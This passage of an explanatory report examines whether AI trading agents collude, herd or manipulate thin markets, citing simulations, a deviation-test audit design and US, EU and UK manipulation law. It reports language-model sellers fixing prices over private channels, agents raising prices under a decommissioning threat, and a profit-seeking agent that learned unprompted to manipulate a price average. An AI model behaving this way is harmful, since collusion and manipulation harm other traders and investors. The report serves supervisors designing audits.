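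### Why shared errors do not cancel out

The effect of shared errors depends on how closely the agents' orders are correlated. Suppose N agents each place an order with a standard deviation of s shares, and the correlation between any two orders is ρ (rho). The variance of their total order is then

N × s² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

The table applies this to ten agents in the $10 stock, with s at 1,000 shares and λ at $0.0001 per share. As in Kyle's market, every order executes at the final price, so each agent pays for the price movement that all ten cause.

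| Correlation between orders | Standard deviation of total order (shares) | Typical effect on price | Expected cost of price impact per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,162 | $0.32 | $100 |
| 0.4 | 6,782 | $0.68 | $460 |
| 0.7 | 8,544 | $0.85 | $730 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $1.00 | $1,000 |

The difference grows with the number of agents. Going from ten agents to a hundred multiplies the standard deviation of the total by about three if the orders are unrelated, but by almost ten if the correlation is 0.7. This calculation keeps λ fixed, but in Meng and Chen's model (*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, 2026), the market maker lowers λ somewhat when AI traders' orders are correlated, because it can predict part of them.

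The last column helps separate herding from profitable coordination. At a correlation of 0.7, each agent pays over seven times as much for price impact as it would among unrelated traders. A supervisor who finds closely correlated orders should therefore check whether the agents gained from trading alongside each other. If they did not, herding is the more likely explanation.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among language-model forecasters trained with direct preference optimization, a common final stage of training in which a model learns to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. The average correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, which made ten agents equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Adding agents hardly helps, since by the formula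 above five are equivalent to 1.3 independent forecasters and forty to 1.4. A market of ten agents scored 67.6 per cent, slightly below the 70.2 per cent that one agent scored alone.

Much of the similarity came from the final stage of training. When Begin and colleagues compared models that differed only in that stage, preference optimization raised the correlation between the models' forecasting errors by 0.24 to 0.46. Two firms could choose different base models and still end up with similar agents if the developers used similar final training. Mixing models lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The correlation between the agents' orders could be higher or lower than the correlation between their forecasting errors, depending on how each agent turns a forecast into a trade.

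Errors can also build up over time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out that most research on shared models looks at single decisions, whereas agents in a market change the conditions they will face next. If ten agents overvalue a stock and buy it, the price rises. Agents that read the rise as good news may then buy more, even though there is no new information about the company.

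### Q-learners and language models in coordination games

In the mutual-fund experiment of Anand and colleagues, investors do better by matching what others do. Of the fund's 50 investors, 30 decide whether to withdraw and 20 always stay. Withdrawing pays a guaranteed $1. Staying pays more when the fund's investments are strong, as measured by θ (theta), but less when others withdraw, because the fund must sell assets at a loss to pay them. When θ is 0.55, an investor who stays gets $1.10 if everybody stays, but about 72 cents if the other 29 withdraw. Staying is better as long as no more than 13 others withdraw.

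After 500,000 rounds of training, all the Q-learners withdrew when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above. An investor would switch at that value if it expected each of the others to stay or withdraw with equal probability, which is how Q-learners behave early in training, when they explore at random. At 0.55, all 30 therefore withdrew and earned $1.00 each, although they would have earned $1.10 each if all had stayed. When the fund could default, they withdrew even in situations where staying was better whatever the others did, because of a learning bias much like over-pruning.

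Sharing a model and a prompt did not guarantee that the language-model investors would act alike. They were 30 copies of DeepSeek R1 with identical instructions, and the researchers had set the model's randomness to its minimum, but at 0.55 the copies still disagreed. Some expected the others to stay, some expected them to withdraw, and some assumed even odds or planned for the worst case. Anand and colleagues attribute the split to tiny numerical differences between runs that changed the model's reasoning. They took the copies' expectations from written reasoning, which may be unreliable, but the copies' decisions also differed.

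The researchers then gave each investor a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the exact value. The language models became more consistent, with all of them reasoning that investors would withdraw below some cut-off. Depending on their estimates, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed. The Q-learners became less consistent, and some kept withdrawing while others stayed. An assessor therefore can't assume that agents with the same market data will act more alike than agents with slightly different data.

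Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, studied a game in which two Q-learners each decide whether to attack a currency. An attack costs 18 and, if it succeeds, brings in θ, a measure of the pressure on the currency. When θ is between 0 and 100, an attack succeeds only if both agents attack. An agent that thought its partner equally likely to attack or not would expect an attack to bring in θ/2, which exceeds the cost of 18 when θ is above 36. In 1,000 simulated sessions for each setting, the pairs almost always attacked together when θ was above 36 and rarely did when it was below, even between 18 and 36, where a joint attack would have been profitable. People in a similar experiment, which Yang cites, coordinated on the risky choice only about 12 per cent of the time.

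The threshold of 36 follows from the payoffs alone. If two firms trained Q-learners separately, each against simulated partners that began by acting at random, the agents might therefore learn the same threshold and attack together the first time they met. This is only a conjecture, because Yang trained the agents together, as did Anand and colleagues. The firms would also need to use similar training settings. When Yang raised the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1, the threshold rose to about 40, and when exploration faded very quickly, the agents hardly ever attacked. An assessor therefore can't predict whether two firms' agents will act alike just from knowing that both use Q-learning.

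Yang also reports that agents coordinate on a public signal unrelated to the currency, which would be a worrying way to coordinate without communicating. The evidence for this is weaker, because the agents attacked regardless of the signal's value and so seem to have ignored it. The average θ in these runs was 50, well above 36, so attacking every time was sensible for agents with no useful information.

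Both agents profit at once from a currency attack, but only the agents that manage to sell profit from a joint pump. Yang's experiment is therefore better evidence of whether similar agents would start buying together than of whether they would hold their shares until the peak.

### Language models in auctions

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would keep prices high together. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. They first compared ten sessions in which the sellers could message each other with ten in which they could not. In the later comparisons, sellers could message each other in every session.

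| Sellers | Messages | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on GPT-4.1 | No | $87.71 | $613 |
| Five on GPT-4.1 | Yes | $90.52 | $451 |
| Five on GPT-4.1, under pressure from management | Yes | $96.26 | $378 |
| Five on GPT-4.1, mixed buyers | Yes | $91.44 | $603 |
| Five on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mixed buyers | Yes | $88.63 | $536 |
| Three on GPT-4.1 and two on Claude, mixed buyers | Yes | $89.37 | $638 |

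Only the first row bears on silent coordination. Sellers that could not communicate did not ask for more than the competitive price after the tenth round, although all five ran on the same model and expressed some interest in cooperating in their written plans. Sellers that could send messages agreed on higher prices and kept them closer together, but made less money because buyers often refused those prices. Dividing their profit by the average margin suggests that they sold about 43 of a possible 150 lots, compared with about 80 for the silent sellers.

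The effect of mixing models is unclear. The mixed group earned the most, which suggests that agents don't need to share a model to collude, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals of all three groups overlap. The wording of instructions had a larger effect on prices. When a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission agents with thin margins, the average price rose by almost $6, although sales fell to about 23 lots. If a vendor supplied such an instruction to several firms, their agents could raise prices together without any contact.

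Prices away from $90 may result from poor trading rather than collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) finds that auctions among language models converge less well on the competitive price than auctions among people, and that model families differ widely. Aldridge describes a 1993 experiment in which programs that bid at random, but never at a loss, traded almost as efficiently as people. Language models can therefore do worse than people at a task that nearly random programs do well, so an assessor should rule out poor trading before suspecting collusion.

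*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports much more blatant behaviour. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds on an invented exchange for highly illiquid assets and could send each other private messages. Another language model, o3, read the records and scored each game out of ten for illegal conduct. The share of games scoring seven or more ranged from 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 per cent for Grok 4. Sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns to win.

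The prompts made collusion easier without suggesting it. They set profit as the only goal and described each agent as purely an execution algorithm, with risk checks outside its remit. A model with those instructions has less reason to consider whether its conduct is acceptable. The post leaves a test with an explicit ban on price coordination to future work. The scoring is also open to doubt because o3 was both a grader and one of the models tested, and the score reflects what the agents wrote, not how far they moved the price. When agents on the same side of the market could not message each other, some messaged agents on the other side to arrange trades. The study therefore shows what such agents do with a private channel, and its main lesson for a supervisor is to check that no such channel exists before treating similar behaviour as tacit.

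### Markets that mix different models

Newer simulations place several models in one market, which is closer to what an exchange would see. *Machine Spirits* (2026) had six different language models trade the same asset and repeated the experiment 50 times, changing only the random seed. The market behaved very differently from run to run, while markets with a single model were more uniform. Yet the six models still shared much of their error. The part common to all six made up 41 per cent of the average squared forecasting error, compared with about 17 per cent if their errors had been unrelated. The 41 per cent figure corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.3 between the models' errors.

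Mixing models doesn't necessarily prevent collusion either. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study in which pairs of firms, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose how much to produce. Some pairs used the same model and others combined two. According to the paper, differences between the models did not reliably disrupt collusion, and pairs using the same model did not collude more strongly by converging on each other. But when Keppo and colleagues paired a Q-learner with a language model, the two failed to sustain collusion. Two agents that learn in different ways may be harder to coordinate than two language models from different companies, though a few pricing and production games are weak evidence for that.

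The mix of models that firms have installed may also differ from the mix that is trading at a given moment. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* examines which models respond to a particular piece of news, using 15 agents, five each on Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. If an announcement prompts only the Llama agents to trade, the market will behave for a while as if it had a single model. An assessor should therefore look at which agents trade together after the same event, as well as counting the models in use.

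An assessor also needs a single-model baseline to see what mixing models changes. Ouyang and Sui provide a usable design. They ran markets of 20 traders that all used the same model, testing 14 models this way, and markets of 24 traders split evenly between two models.

### Who uses trading agents, and on which models

Reliable figures on autonomous trading agents are scarce, and the most striking come from prediction markets. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, an opinion piece by a hydrologist with no trading experience, cites the analytics platform LayerHub as reporting that AI agents operate more than 30 per cent of the wallets on Polymarket. It also says that 14 of the exchange's 20 most profitable accounts are reportedly bots.

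These numbers are a poor measure of how much learning agents trade. One person can open many wallets, and a wallet may hold a few dollars or millions, so the share of wallets run by agents doesn't tell us their share of trading. The article also doesn't explain how LayerHub distinguishes an AI agent from a script with fixed rules, and many of the profitable bots could be scripts.

The evidence on which models they use is weaker still. The article claims that virtually all these systems run on the same few foundation models, but gives no count. It cites a survey of 906 developers in which 71 per cent of those who regularly used AI coding agents used Claude Code. But a developer can write a trading agent with Claude Code and have a different model decide what to trade. A popular coding tool could still make agents more alike if it tends to suggest the same defaults, such as the same formula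 for sizing bets.

For professional investors, the published figures cover much more than autonomous trading. Yang cites a 2018 poll in which 56 per cent of responding hedge funds used AI or machine learning somewhere in their investment process. Meng and Chen cite a 2025 figure from an industry body that about 91 per cent of hedge funds use or plan to use AI tools. Either figure would include a fund that only has an AI assistant summarise company reports. CNA reports that a Bank of England committee concluded that the financial system had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose a systemic risk, though it expected the risk to grow. The hydrologist replies that the committee watches regulated firms and would miss thousands of individuals who build their own agents.

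Meng and Chen try to infer similarity from the quarterly holdings that 10,957 institutional managers reported to the SEC between 2013 and 2024. They estimate that the correlation between AI traders' signals is about 0.60 and that about 70% of institutions use AI. But in their formula, 0.60 is the weight on the noise that AI traders share. If shared and individual noise are equally large, the correlation between two traders' errors is the square of that weight, or 0.36. They estimate the share of institutions using AI from how similar portfolios have become, so that estimate can't also be evidence that AI made the portfolios similar. Quarterly holdings also can't show whether two managers traded in the same hour or even the same month.

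None of these sources counts the AI agents trading small stocks. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on language-model traders, describes correlated signals and simultaneous exits by similar agents as "mechanistically plausible" risks rather than recorded events. In the hypothetical case, the supervisor would have to ask both firms which models, training data, settings and vendors they use.

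## Testing whether agents punish defection or only share a habit

Suppose a supervisor learns that on days when the $10 stock is worth $11, the two firms' agents each order about 2,650 shares. Competing traders would order about 3,540, and each agent earns an eighth more by holding back. A cartel would trade this way, but so might two agents with the same bad habit. A deviation test can help distinguish them. Tran and Yu built an audit around this test and applied it to Q-learners and language models.

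### Four reasons for the same profits

Agents may hold back because they expect punishment, follow a fixed rule, have a learning bias such as over-pruning, or misjudge how their orders move the price.

| Why the agents hold back | Rival's response to a forced deviation | Further evidence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Trades aggressively enough to make the deviation lose money | Agents that value only current profit do not respond | Weaken the link between one agent's trades and the other's response |
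| Fixed rule | None | The agent trades the same way without a rival | Change its instructions or training |
| Learning bias | None | Restraint disappears under a different learning rule | Correct the learning rule |
| Misread market | None | Orders barely change when the market becomes deeper or thinner | Use an agent that can work out its price impact |

The cause also affects how long the restraint is likely to last. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of collusion among Q-learning firms that set prices. In naive collusion, prices stay high even though a firm could gain by undercutting, so the outcome is generally not an equilibrium. Under a grim trigger, one price cut leads to permanent competition, so sufficiently patient firms have no reason to cut. Improving an agent would therefore tend to end naive collusion but could leave a punishment scheme intact.

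### Copying the market

The deviation test has five steps:

1. Run the market until the agents have settled, then save its complete state, including each agent's history and notes.
2. Make two copies and give them the same future asset values and noise orders. For language models, also give them the same seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices a model makes when it writes.
3. In one copy, replace one agent's action for a single period. Tran and Yu use either the action that maximises its current profit or a more visible change, such as a 10 per cent price cut.
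4. Let both copies run for several more periods and compare what the rival does in each.
5. Add up the deviating agent's extra profit over the whole test, discounting later periods.

A response counts as punishment only if it is stronger than the response of a rival that does not punish, and if the deviation is unprofitable. In trading, the baseline is no response at all. In pricing, the test is stricter because a firm that only maximises its current profit also lowers its price somewhat when a rival does. If both firms charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63, such a firm would drop to about 1.74, so matching the full cut is a much stronger response.

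In one possible test on the $10 stock, firm A's agent orders 3,977 shares in the altered copy instead of 2,652, which raises its expected profit that day by $166. The next day the shares are again worth $1 more than expected, and A returns to 2,652. B orders 2,652 in the unaltered copy. The table shows A's total expected gain for three possible orders by B in the altered copy, with the second day's profit discounted by 5 per cent.

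| B's order on the second day | B's response (shares) | A's total gain | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,652 | 0 | $166 | No punishment |
| 2,800 | 148 | $130 | A response too weak to deter A |
| 3,536 | 884 | −$44 | Punishment |

If B does not respond, the supervisor should look for a shared rule or learning fault. If B orders 3,536, the supervisor should find out how B's agent detects A's trades. The supervisor should also repeat the test with the roles reversed, since one agent may punish defection while the other does not.

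Using the same random draws in both copies makes the test much more precise. With different noise orders, luck alone would typically make A's profit differ between the copies by about $2,250, and the supervisor would need roughly 740 pairs of copies to distinguish a gain of $166 from zero. With the same noise orders, that difference falls to $625, and about 57 pairs are enough.

Copying a language model exactly is harder. Tran and Yu checked their method by running pairs of copies without any deviation. When they ran the models on their own machines, the rival's orders matched in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. The match rate was 23 to 45 per cent through OpenAI's interface, where the same seed does not always produce the same output. The mismatches made the results less precise but did not bias them.

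### Checks against a false reading

The audit adds three checks. The first uses placebos, which are agents that cannot collude because they trade alone or have a goal that covers only the current period. If the placebos show as much restraint as the agents under test, the threat of punishment isn't needed to explain that restraint.

Another check changes the amount of noise trading, to which informed traders in Kyle's market should scale their orders. Tran and Yu score restraint on an index that is 0 when agents trade as hard as competitors and 1 when they trade as little as a cartel. Any true equilibrium therefore keeps its score. But if each of two agents always orders b shares per unit of value, the score is

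4 × (1 − √2 × b/s),

where s is the standard deviation of noise orders divided by that of the asset's value. With b at 0.88, the score is −6.0 when s is 0.5, −1.0 when s is 1, and 1.5 when s is 2. Two traders running on the language model Qwen3-8B scored −5.1, −1.2 and 1.4. They looked fiercely competitive in the thin market and more restrained than a cartel in the deep one, although they had hardly changed their orders.

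A supervisor of thin markets should therefore be careful with agents built for busier ones. An agent that uses a fixed order size and looks collusive in a busy stock would trade too much in a thin one and lose money.

Explaining the market to the model may not solve this. When the amount of noise quadrupled, a lone Qwen3-8B trader raised its orders by about a quarter. Even after Tran and Yu told it how the price depends on orders, it raised them by only a third. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it raised them to about three and a half times their original size, close to the correct fourfold increase.

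The last check is to run the audit on agents known to punish, to make sure it catches them. Tran and Yu told pairs of Qwen3-8B traders to keep their orders small and to trade hard if the other broke the agreement. When the traders could see each other's orders, they responded clearly to a forced deviation. When they saw only the total order flow, their response was too small to distinguish from zero. Noise also caused so many false alarms that the pair traded almost 40 per cent more than agreed.

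Even agents told to punish therefore struggled to do so in an ordinary noisy market, which supports the earlier calculation that noise hides most cheating. A negative result from such a market is also weaker evidence that agents don't try to punish, because the audit could miss their attempts, though those attempts would probably not deter anyone.

### What the Q-learners did

The audit gave different results for Q-learners that set prices and those that traded. The gains in the table are shares of the profit a competing agent makes in one period.

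| Market | Profit index (0 = competition, 1 = cartel) | Rival's response | Deviating agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | 0.86 | Cuts its price by 1.3 times the original cut | −87% |
| Trading, ordinary noise | 0.46 | None | +23% |
| Trading, low noise | 0.28 | Slightly more aggressive | +1% |

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports that, across 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, the pricing agents started price wars after a rival raised its price as well as after a rival cut it. The paper disputes that these price wars are a form of deterrence. It also matched trained agents against one rival that punishes cuts and another that never reacts, and concluded that the agents have no working model of an opponent. It acknowledges that the reaction to price rises does not by itself rule out punishment, because a trigger rule may respond to any departure from the usual price.

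The disagreement is partly about what punishment means. Tran and Yu count as punishment any response that makes deviating unprofitable, whatever rule produces it, and a firm that loses money by cutting its price has reason to stop whatever the rule. The objection still limits how far a supervisor can generalise from one test. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, the prices that trained agents choose away from their usual path follow no recognisable pattern. An agent that punishes a 10 per cent cut may ignore a 5 per cent one, so an auditor should test cuts of several sizes.

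In ordinary noisy trading, the agents' orders were 86 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level, yet neither agent responded when the other defected. Tran and Yu also trained agents that valued only current profit. These traded even less than a cartel would, so the threat of future punishment cannot explain the restraint. Once Tran and Yu corrected the over-pruning bias, both agents traded slightly more aggressively than competitors would.

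At low noise, the rival responded in all five training runs, significantly in three. Agents that valued only current profit did not respond, which suggests that the patient agents had learned something like punishment. But the average response was only 0.41 shares. This market's competitive profit of 55.6 per period implies competitive orders of about 167 shares per unit of value, so the response was about a quarter of one per cent of that amount.

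### Comparison with the price-trigger result

Dou and colleagues also found no response in noisy markets, but in a quiet market their agents responded much more strongly than the other study's agents did. The two studies trained their agents under different conditions.

| | Price-trigger experiment | Low-noise audit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of noise orders | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.15 |
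| Orders to choose from | 15, from just below the cartel's order to just above the competitive one | 31, from large sales to large purchases |
| Memory of the last period | Price and asset value | Price |
| Profit index | About 0.75 | 0.28 |

Memory may be the most important difference. A high price could mean the asset was worth a lot or that a rival bought too much, and an agent can often tell which if it remembers the value as well as the price, but not from the price alone. The learning rate may matter too. At 0.15, an agent's estimates depend heavily on its most recent results, so luck can easily hide the small advantage of a well-timed punishment.

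The audited agents also had less extra profit to protect. With a profit index of 0.28, they earned only about 3.5 per cent more than competitors, compared with more than 9 per cent in the other experiment. Researchers could find out which difference matters by auditing agents trained with Dou and colleagues' settings, then changing one setting at a time. For now, there is stronger evidence that Q-learners punish each other when setting prices than when trading on information.

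### Collusion that a better learning rule removes

Economists were already debating spurious collusion, meaning high prices or profits that come from the way agents learn. According to *Learning to Charge More*, Banchio and Mantegazza showed in 2023 that independent learning agents can synchronise their actions without explicit coordination. Two synchronised agents often see what happens when both hold back or both compete, but rarely what one would earn by competing while the other holds back, so neither learns that this would be more profitable.

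*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies bandit algorithms, which learn the average payoff of each action but don't track a rival's past behaviour, so they can't punish defection. Two identical bandits that choose without randomness still always end up colluding. A broad class of randomised bandits never colludes in the long run, including a common kind that keeps exploring at a constant rate. Slight randomness or small differences between otherwise deterministic algorithms may not be enough to prevent collusion.

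Constant exploration costs money in a live market because some of the agent's orders are random. In 2022, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes examined a different correction, the one Tran and Yu used on their traders. After each period, the agent also calculates what its other possible orders would have earned. In the $10 stock, an agent that bought 2,652 shares at $10.40 when they were worth $11 made about $1,590. It can calculate that buying 3,977 would have raised the price to about $10.53 and earned about $1,890. Because the agent judges every order under the same luck, a bad day no longer counts against only the order it placed.

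Auctions give similar results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Q-learning bidders settled on low bids when the winner paid its own bid, but they bid highly competitively once they received additional information. A trading agent would need a reliable estimate of price impact to make the calculation above, and such estimates are rough for thinly traded stocks. The correction may therefore work less well in the markets where a supervisor most wants it.

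Firms may also prefer to keep the bias. Compte (2023), in *Q-learning with biased policy rules*, studied Q-learners whose rules can systematically favour some actions, such as cooperative ones. He found that equilibrium biases, which no player would gain by changing alone, can strongly encourage collusion. Competition between developers may therefore fail to remove a bias that benefits them all.

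An agent's response to a forced change can be spurious too. Lillo and Macrì describe a study of electricity and battery markets in which trained agents punished departures from collusive behaviour. The researchers suspected that the apparent collusion came from too little exploration and the agents' starting values. A supervisor should therefore rerun training with more exploration or a different learning rule before concluding that a punishment scheme is robust.

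### Language models trained on profit

Tran and Yu also trained small language models, mostly Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning. When two copies learned to trade against each other, the model settled on an order size exactly equal to the number shown as the asset's value. In a deep market, this habit earned each copy 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would. But the model placed the same orders when it traded alone, and neither copy responded to a deviation. In a shallower market, a separately trained model with the same habit earned only 0.3 times the competitive profit.

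In the pricing game, what the model learned depended on the rival it trained against. The table shows how copies of each trained model behaved when Tran and Yu played them against each other and forced one to cut its price by 10 per cent. Profits and gains are relative to the competitive profit for one period, and the last row is from the first training run.

| Rival during training | Profit of each copy | Share of the cut that the other copy matched | Gain from the cut |
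|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.05 | None | −8% |
| One that always copied its last price | 1.50 | None | +39% |
| One that often undercut it | 1.49 | All | −18% |

The first model learned a fixed markup over cost. Its price was already near the competitive level, so the cut lost money without any punishment. The second learned that undercutting its training rival was unprofitable, but it never learned to punish a rival. The third learned to match its rival's price cuts, which turned out to punish cuts by its own copies. The second and third pairs charged almost identical prices and earned almost identical profits, so a supervisor couldn't tell from their normal behaviour which pair was keeping its prices up by punishment.

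The punishment was fragile, making a 10 per cent cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. In the first of these runs, cuts of up to 5 per cent were still profitable. A price war would have stopped the training rival from undercutting and would have been profitable overall, but the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in the roughly 40,000 responses of each run. When Tran and Yu forced price wars during training, the model learned to use them, but mostly in situations similar to the forced ones. Q-learners, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed 30 times as much experience.

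These results give a supervisor a reason to ask which simulated rivals a firm trained its agent against. If the firms' agents learned from different rivals, one may punish price cuts while the other is merely deterred from making them. Tran and Yu found this when they paired the second and third models. The second lost money when it cut its price, but the third could profit by cutting its own.

The contents of the prompt can also affect the prices agents choose. When Tran and Yu added the line "Reference price: 1.34" to the prompts of 19 trained models, 16 started at that price almost every time, and 12 then kept to it. A data vendor that put the same reference number in several firms' prompts might align their agents' prices without punishment or contact.

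### Language models that only follow a prompt

Language models without this training rarely punished anyone. Across 140 deviation tests on traders that had not been told to punish, including some of the trained models, Tran and Yu found two significant responses, about what chance would produce. The untrained traders also earned no more than competing traders would, so they had no cartel profits to protect. The tests therefore give little evidence of how such agents would behave if they did earn cartel profits. When untrained Qwen3-8B traders could exchange messages, they often proposed acting together, but they made no threats and still did not respond to deviations.

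Only one of nine prompted pricing models, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts. It matched a 10 per cent cut in full, while a firm maximising only its current profit would have followed about 37 per cent of it. It reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, though. Tran and Yu rebuilt one of those two sessions with the same history and notes, but told the model to consider only current profit. Its notes still contained a rule to match price cuts, yet it followed only 40 per cent of the cut.

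The change suggests that GPT-5.2 was responding to the value of future profit, and that a firm can weaken such behaviour by rewriting one sentence.

### Where the audit stops

The audit needs working copies of the agents, which only the firms or their suppliers have. If an agent cannot be copied, Tran and Yu suggest testing it in a replica of its market or comparing its reactions across similar markets, though the results are less precise. Trading records alone are a weaker substitute. In the pricing experiments, the prices of a model that valued only current profit showed the same statistical link to its rival's past price that other researchers had read as a sign of punishment.

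The standard test may also miss some punishment schemes. It forces a deviation for only one period, so an agent that retaliates only against repeated cheating could appear harmless. Tran and Yu stopped their Q-learners from learning before testing them, but an agent that keeps learning in a live market might start or stop punishing later, so a supervisor would have to repeat the test.

The models were small or, in most cases, cheap to run. Tran and Yu did not test agents with tools or the most advanced models from companies other than OpenAI. Kyle's market also leaves out many features of a real exchange. In most of the experiments with language models, the market maker could not adjust its pricing to the agents.

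None of the tests involved a joint bubble. An auditor could adapt the method to planning agents by forcing one to sell during the rise. The other agent's response would be hard to interpret, because any trader might sell when the price falls, whether or not it is punishing anyone, so the auditor would need a placebo that follows the price but has no partner. The copies would also have to run into the next episode, because an agent that has sold all its shares can be punished only by losing future cooperation. They would have to include realistic trend-chasing investors too, because those investors' reactions determine whether selling early is profitable.

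## Deciding which laws the conduct breaks

A deviation test might show that the two firms' agents punish each other, but that would not prove that either firm broke the law. Laws against manipulation and collusion apply to people and companies, and many of them depend on what those people intended or agreed. Three versions of the facts at firm A would produce the same trading records but different legal results:

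- The developer wanted the manipulation. He trained the agent against simulated trend-chasers so that it would learn to push the price up and sell to them.
- The developer saw signs and carried on. In tests, the agent repeatedly bought without news and sold into the rise it had started, and he deployed it unchanged.
- Nobody knew. The developer told the agent to maximise profit, saw nothing odd in its tests and first heard of the pattern from investigators.

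The third version is realistic. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, describes simulations in which he and his colleagues gave a trading agent a contract whose payout depended on a stock's volume-weighted average price. The agent's only goal was profit. It learned to trade heavily at a loss to move the average, because it gained more on the contract than it lost on the trades. Agents trained with two different learning methods both discovered the scheme.

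The agent lost money to the other traders in that market, so as a group they gained and had no reason to complain. The losers were outsiders whose contracts depended on the average price. Each simulation had only one manipulator, so the results show that an agent can learn to manipulate without instructions, but not that several would do it together.

### US securities law

The US provision closest to the invented case is section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* reproduces. A person violates it by making a series of transactions, alone or with others, that raises or lowers a security's price or creates active trading in it, "for the purpose of inducing the purchase or sale of such security by others". A violation does not require a lie or a fake order. In 2010 Congress extended the provision to securities not listed on a national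 exchange, which matters for thin markets because many of the smallest companies trade elsewhere.

Section 10(b) of the same act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 ban manipulative and deceptive devices more generally. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Section 10(b) requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. Federal appeals courts generally accept extreme recklessness as enough for fraud, but the standard for manipulation may be higher. Rauterberg describes the two main requirements for manipulation as intent and a manipulative act, whether the SEC or a private investor brings the case.

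Real trades can count as a manipulative act. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld sanctions against two men whose brokerage had propped up a stock with genuine purchases. The court wrote in *Markowski v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (FindLaw) that Congress appears to have decided that manipulation can be illegal solely because of the trader's purpose. It also held that losing money on the trades does not disprove that purpose. The court relied partly on Chevron, a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. The Supreme Court said it was not reopening earlier decisions based on the doctrine, but a court elsewhere could now read section 10(b) more narrowly.

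If the developer at firm A wanted the manipulation, the firm probably broke both provisions. The scheme made money only if others bought, so its purpose was to induce them to buy. Firm B's state of mind doesn't affect A's liability, because a person acting alone can break section 9(a)(2).

If the developer saw only signs of manipulation, the result is uncertain. A developer can know that an agent's purchases may draw in other buyers without having that purpose. A prosecutor could argue that a firm adopts the purpose if it keeps running the agent after learning how it makes money. If the developer deliberately avoided looking further, a court might treat him as having known. But that would still not establish purpose, and section 10(b) helps the prosecutor only if the court accepts recklessness as sufficient for this kind of manipulation.

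If nobody knew, neither provision is likely to apply. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) reports the legal scholar Gregory Scopino's view that a person who builds a trading program without intending manipulation may escape liability under US rules if the program manipulates the market anyway.

One possible exception is section 17(a)(3) of the Securities Act of 1933, which lets the SEC bring a civil case over negligent conduct that operates as a fraud on buyers. The agents did sell at inflated prices, but the SEC would have to persuade a court that real trades, made without any false statement, can defraud buyers even if no one intended to deceive them.

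### US commodities law

If the agents traded a thin futures contract instead of a stock, the Commodity Exchange Act would apply. To prove price manipulation under it, the CFTC has traditionally had to show that the trader

1. could influence the market price,
2. specifically intended to create a price that did not reflect legitimate supply and demand,
3. traded while such an artificial price existed, and
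4. caused it.

The first element, the ability to influence prices, is easy to prove in a thin market. The third, an artificial price, is harder to prove because nobody has settled what a natural price is. The law firm Rahman Ravelli makes the same point about securities, where courts have never established what price supply and demand would produce. The specific intent requirement excludes cases where nobody knew about the manipulation, and probably cases where the developer only saw signs of it.

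The CFTC gained a second route in 2011 with Rule 180.1, which it modelled on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The rule bans manipulative or deceptive schemes carried out intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness means departing so far from ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person did not know what they were doing. A developer who repeatedly saw the agent inflate prices in tests and still deployed it comes close to that description. But at least one federal court has held that the rule covers only fraud, which would require the CFTC to show that the agent's trades also deceived other traders.

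The two US agencies therefore have different tools but largely agree about trades that look genuine. According to CAIA, an association for investment professionals, both hold that such trades can amount to manipulation, depending on the intent behind them.

### Market abuse rules in the EU and UK

The main manipulation offence in the EU's Market Abuse Regulation does not require intent. Under Article 12 of the text on EUR-Lex (2024), a trade, order or other behaviour is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it secures, or is likely to secure, an abnormal or artificial price. The UK kept almost the same wording when it left the EU. *MAR 1.2 Market Abuse*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), states that a person need not have intended to commit market abuse.

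Article 12 also names algorithmic and high-frequency strategies. Orders from such strategies count as manipulation if they have one of these effects by disrupting the trading system, making genuine orders harder to identify, or creating a misleading signal, "in particular by entering orders to initiate or exacerbate a trend". That phrase fits agents that buy as a price rises and then sell to the investors who follow the trend.

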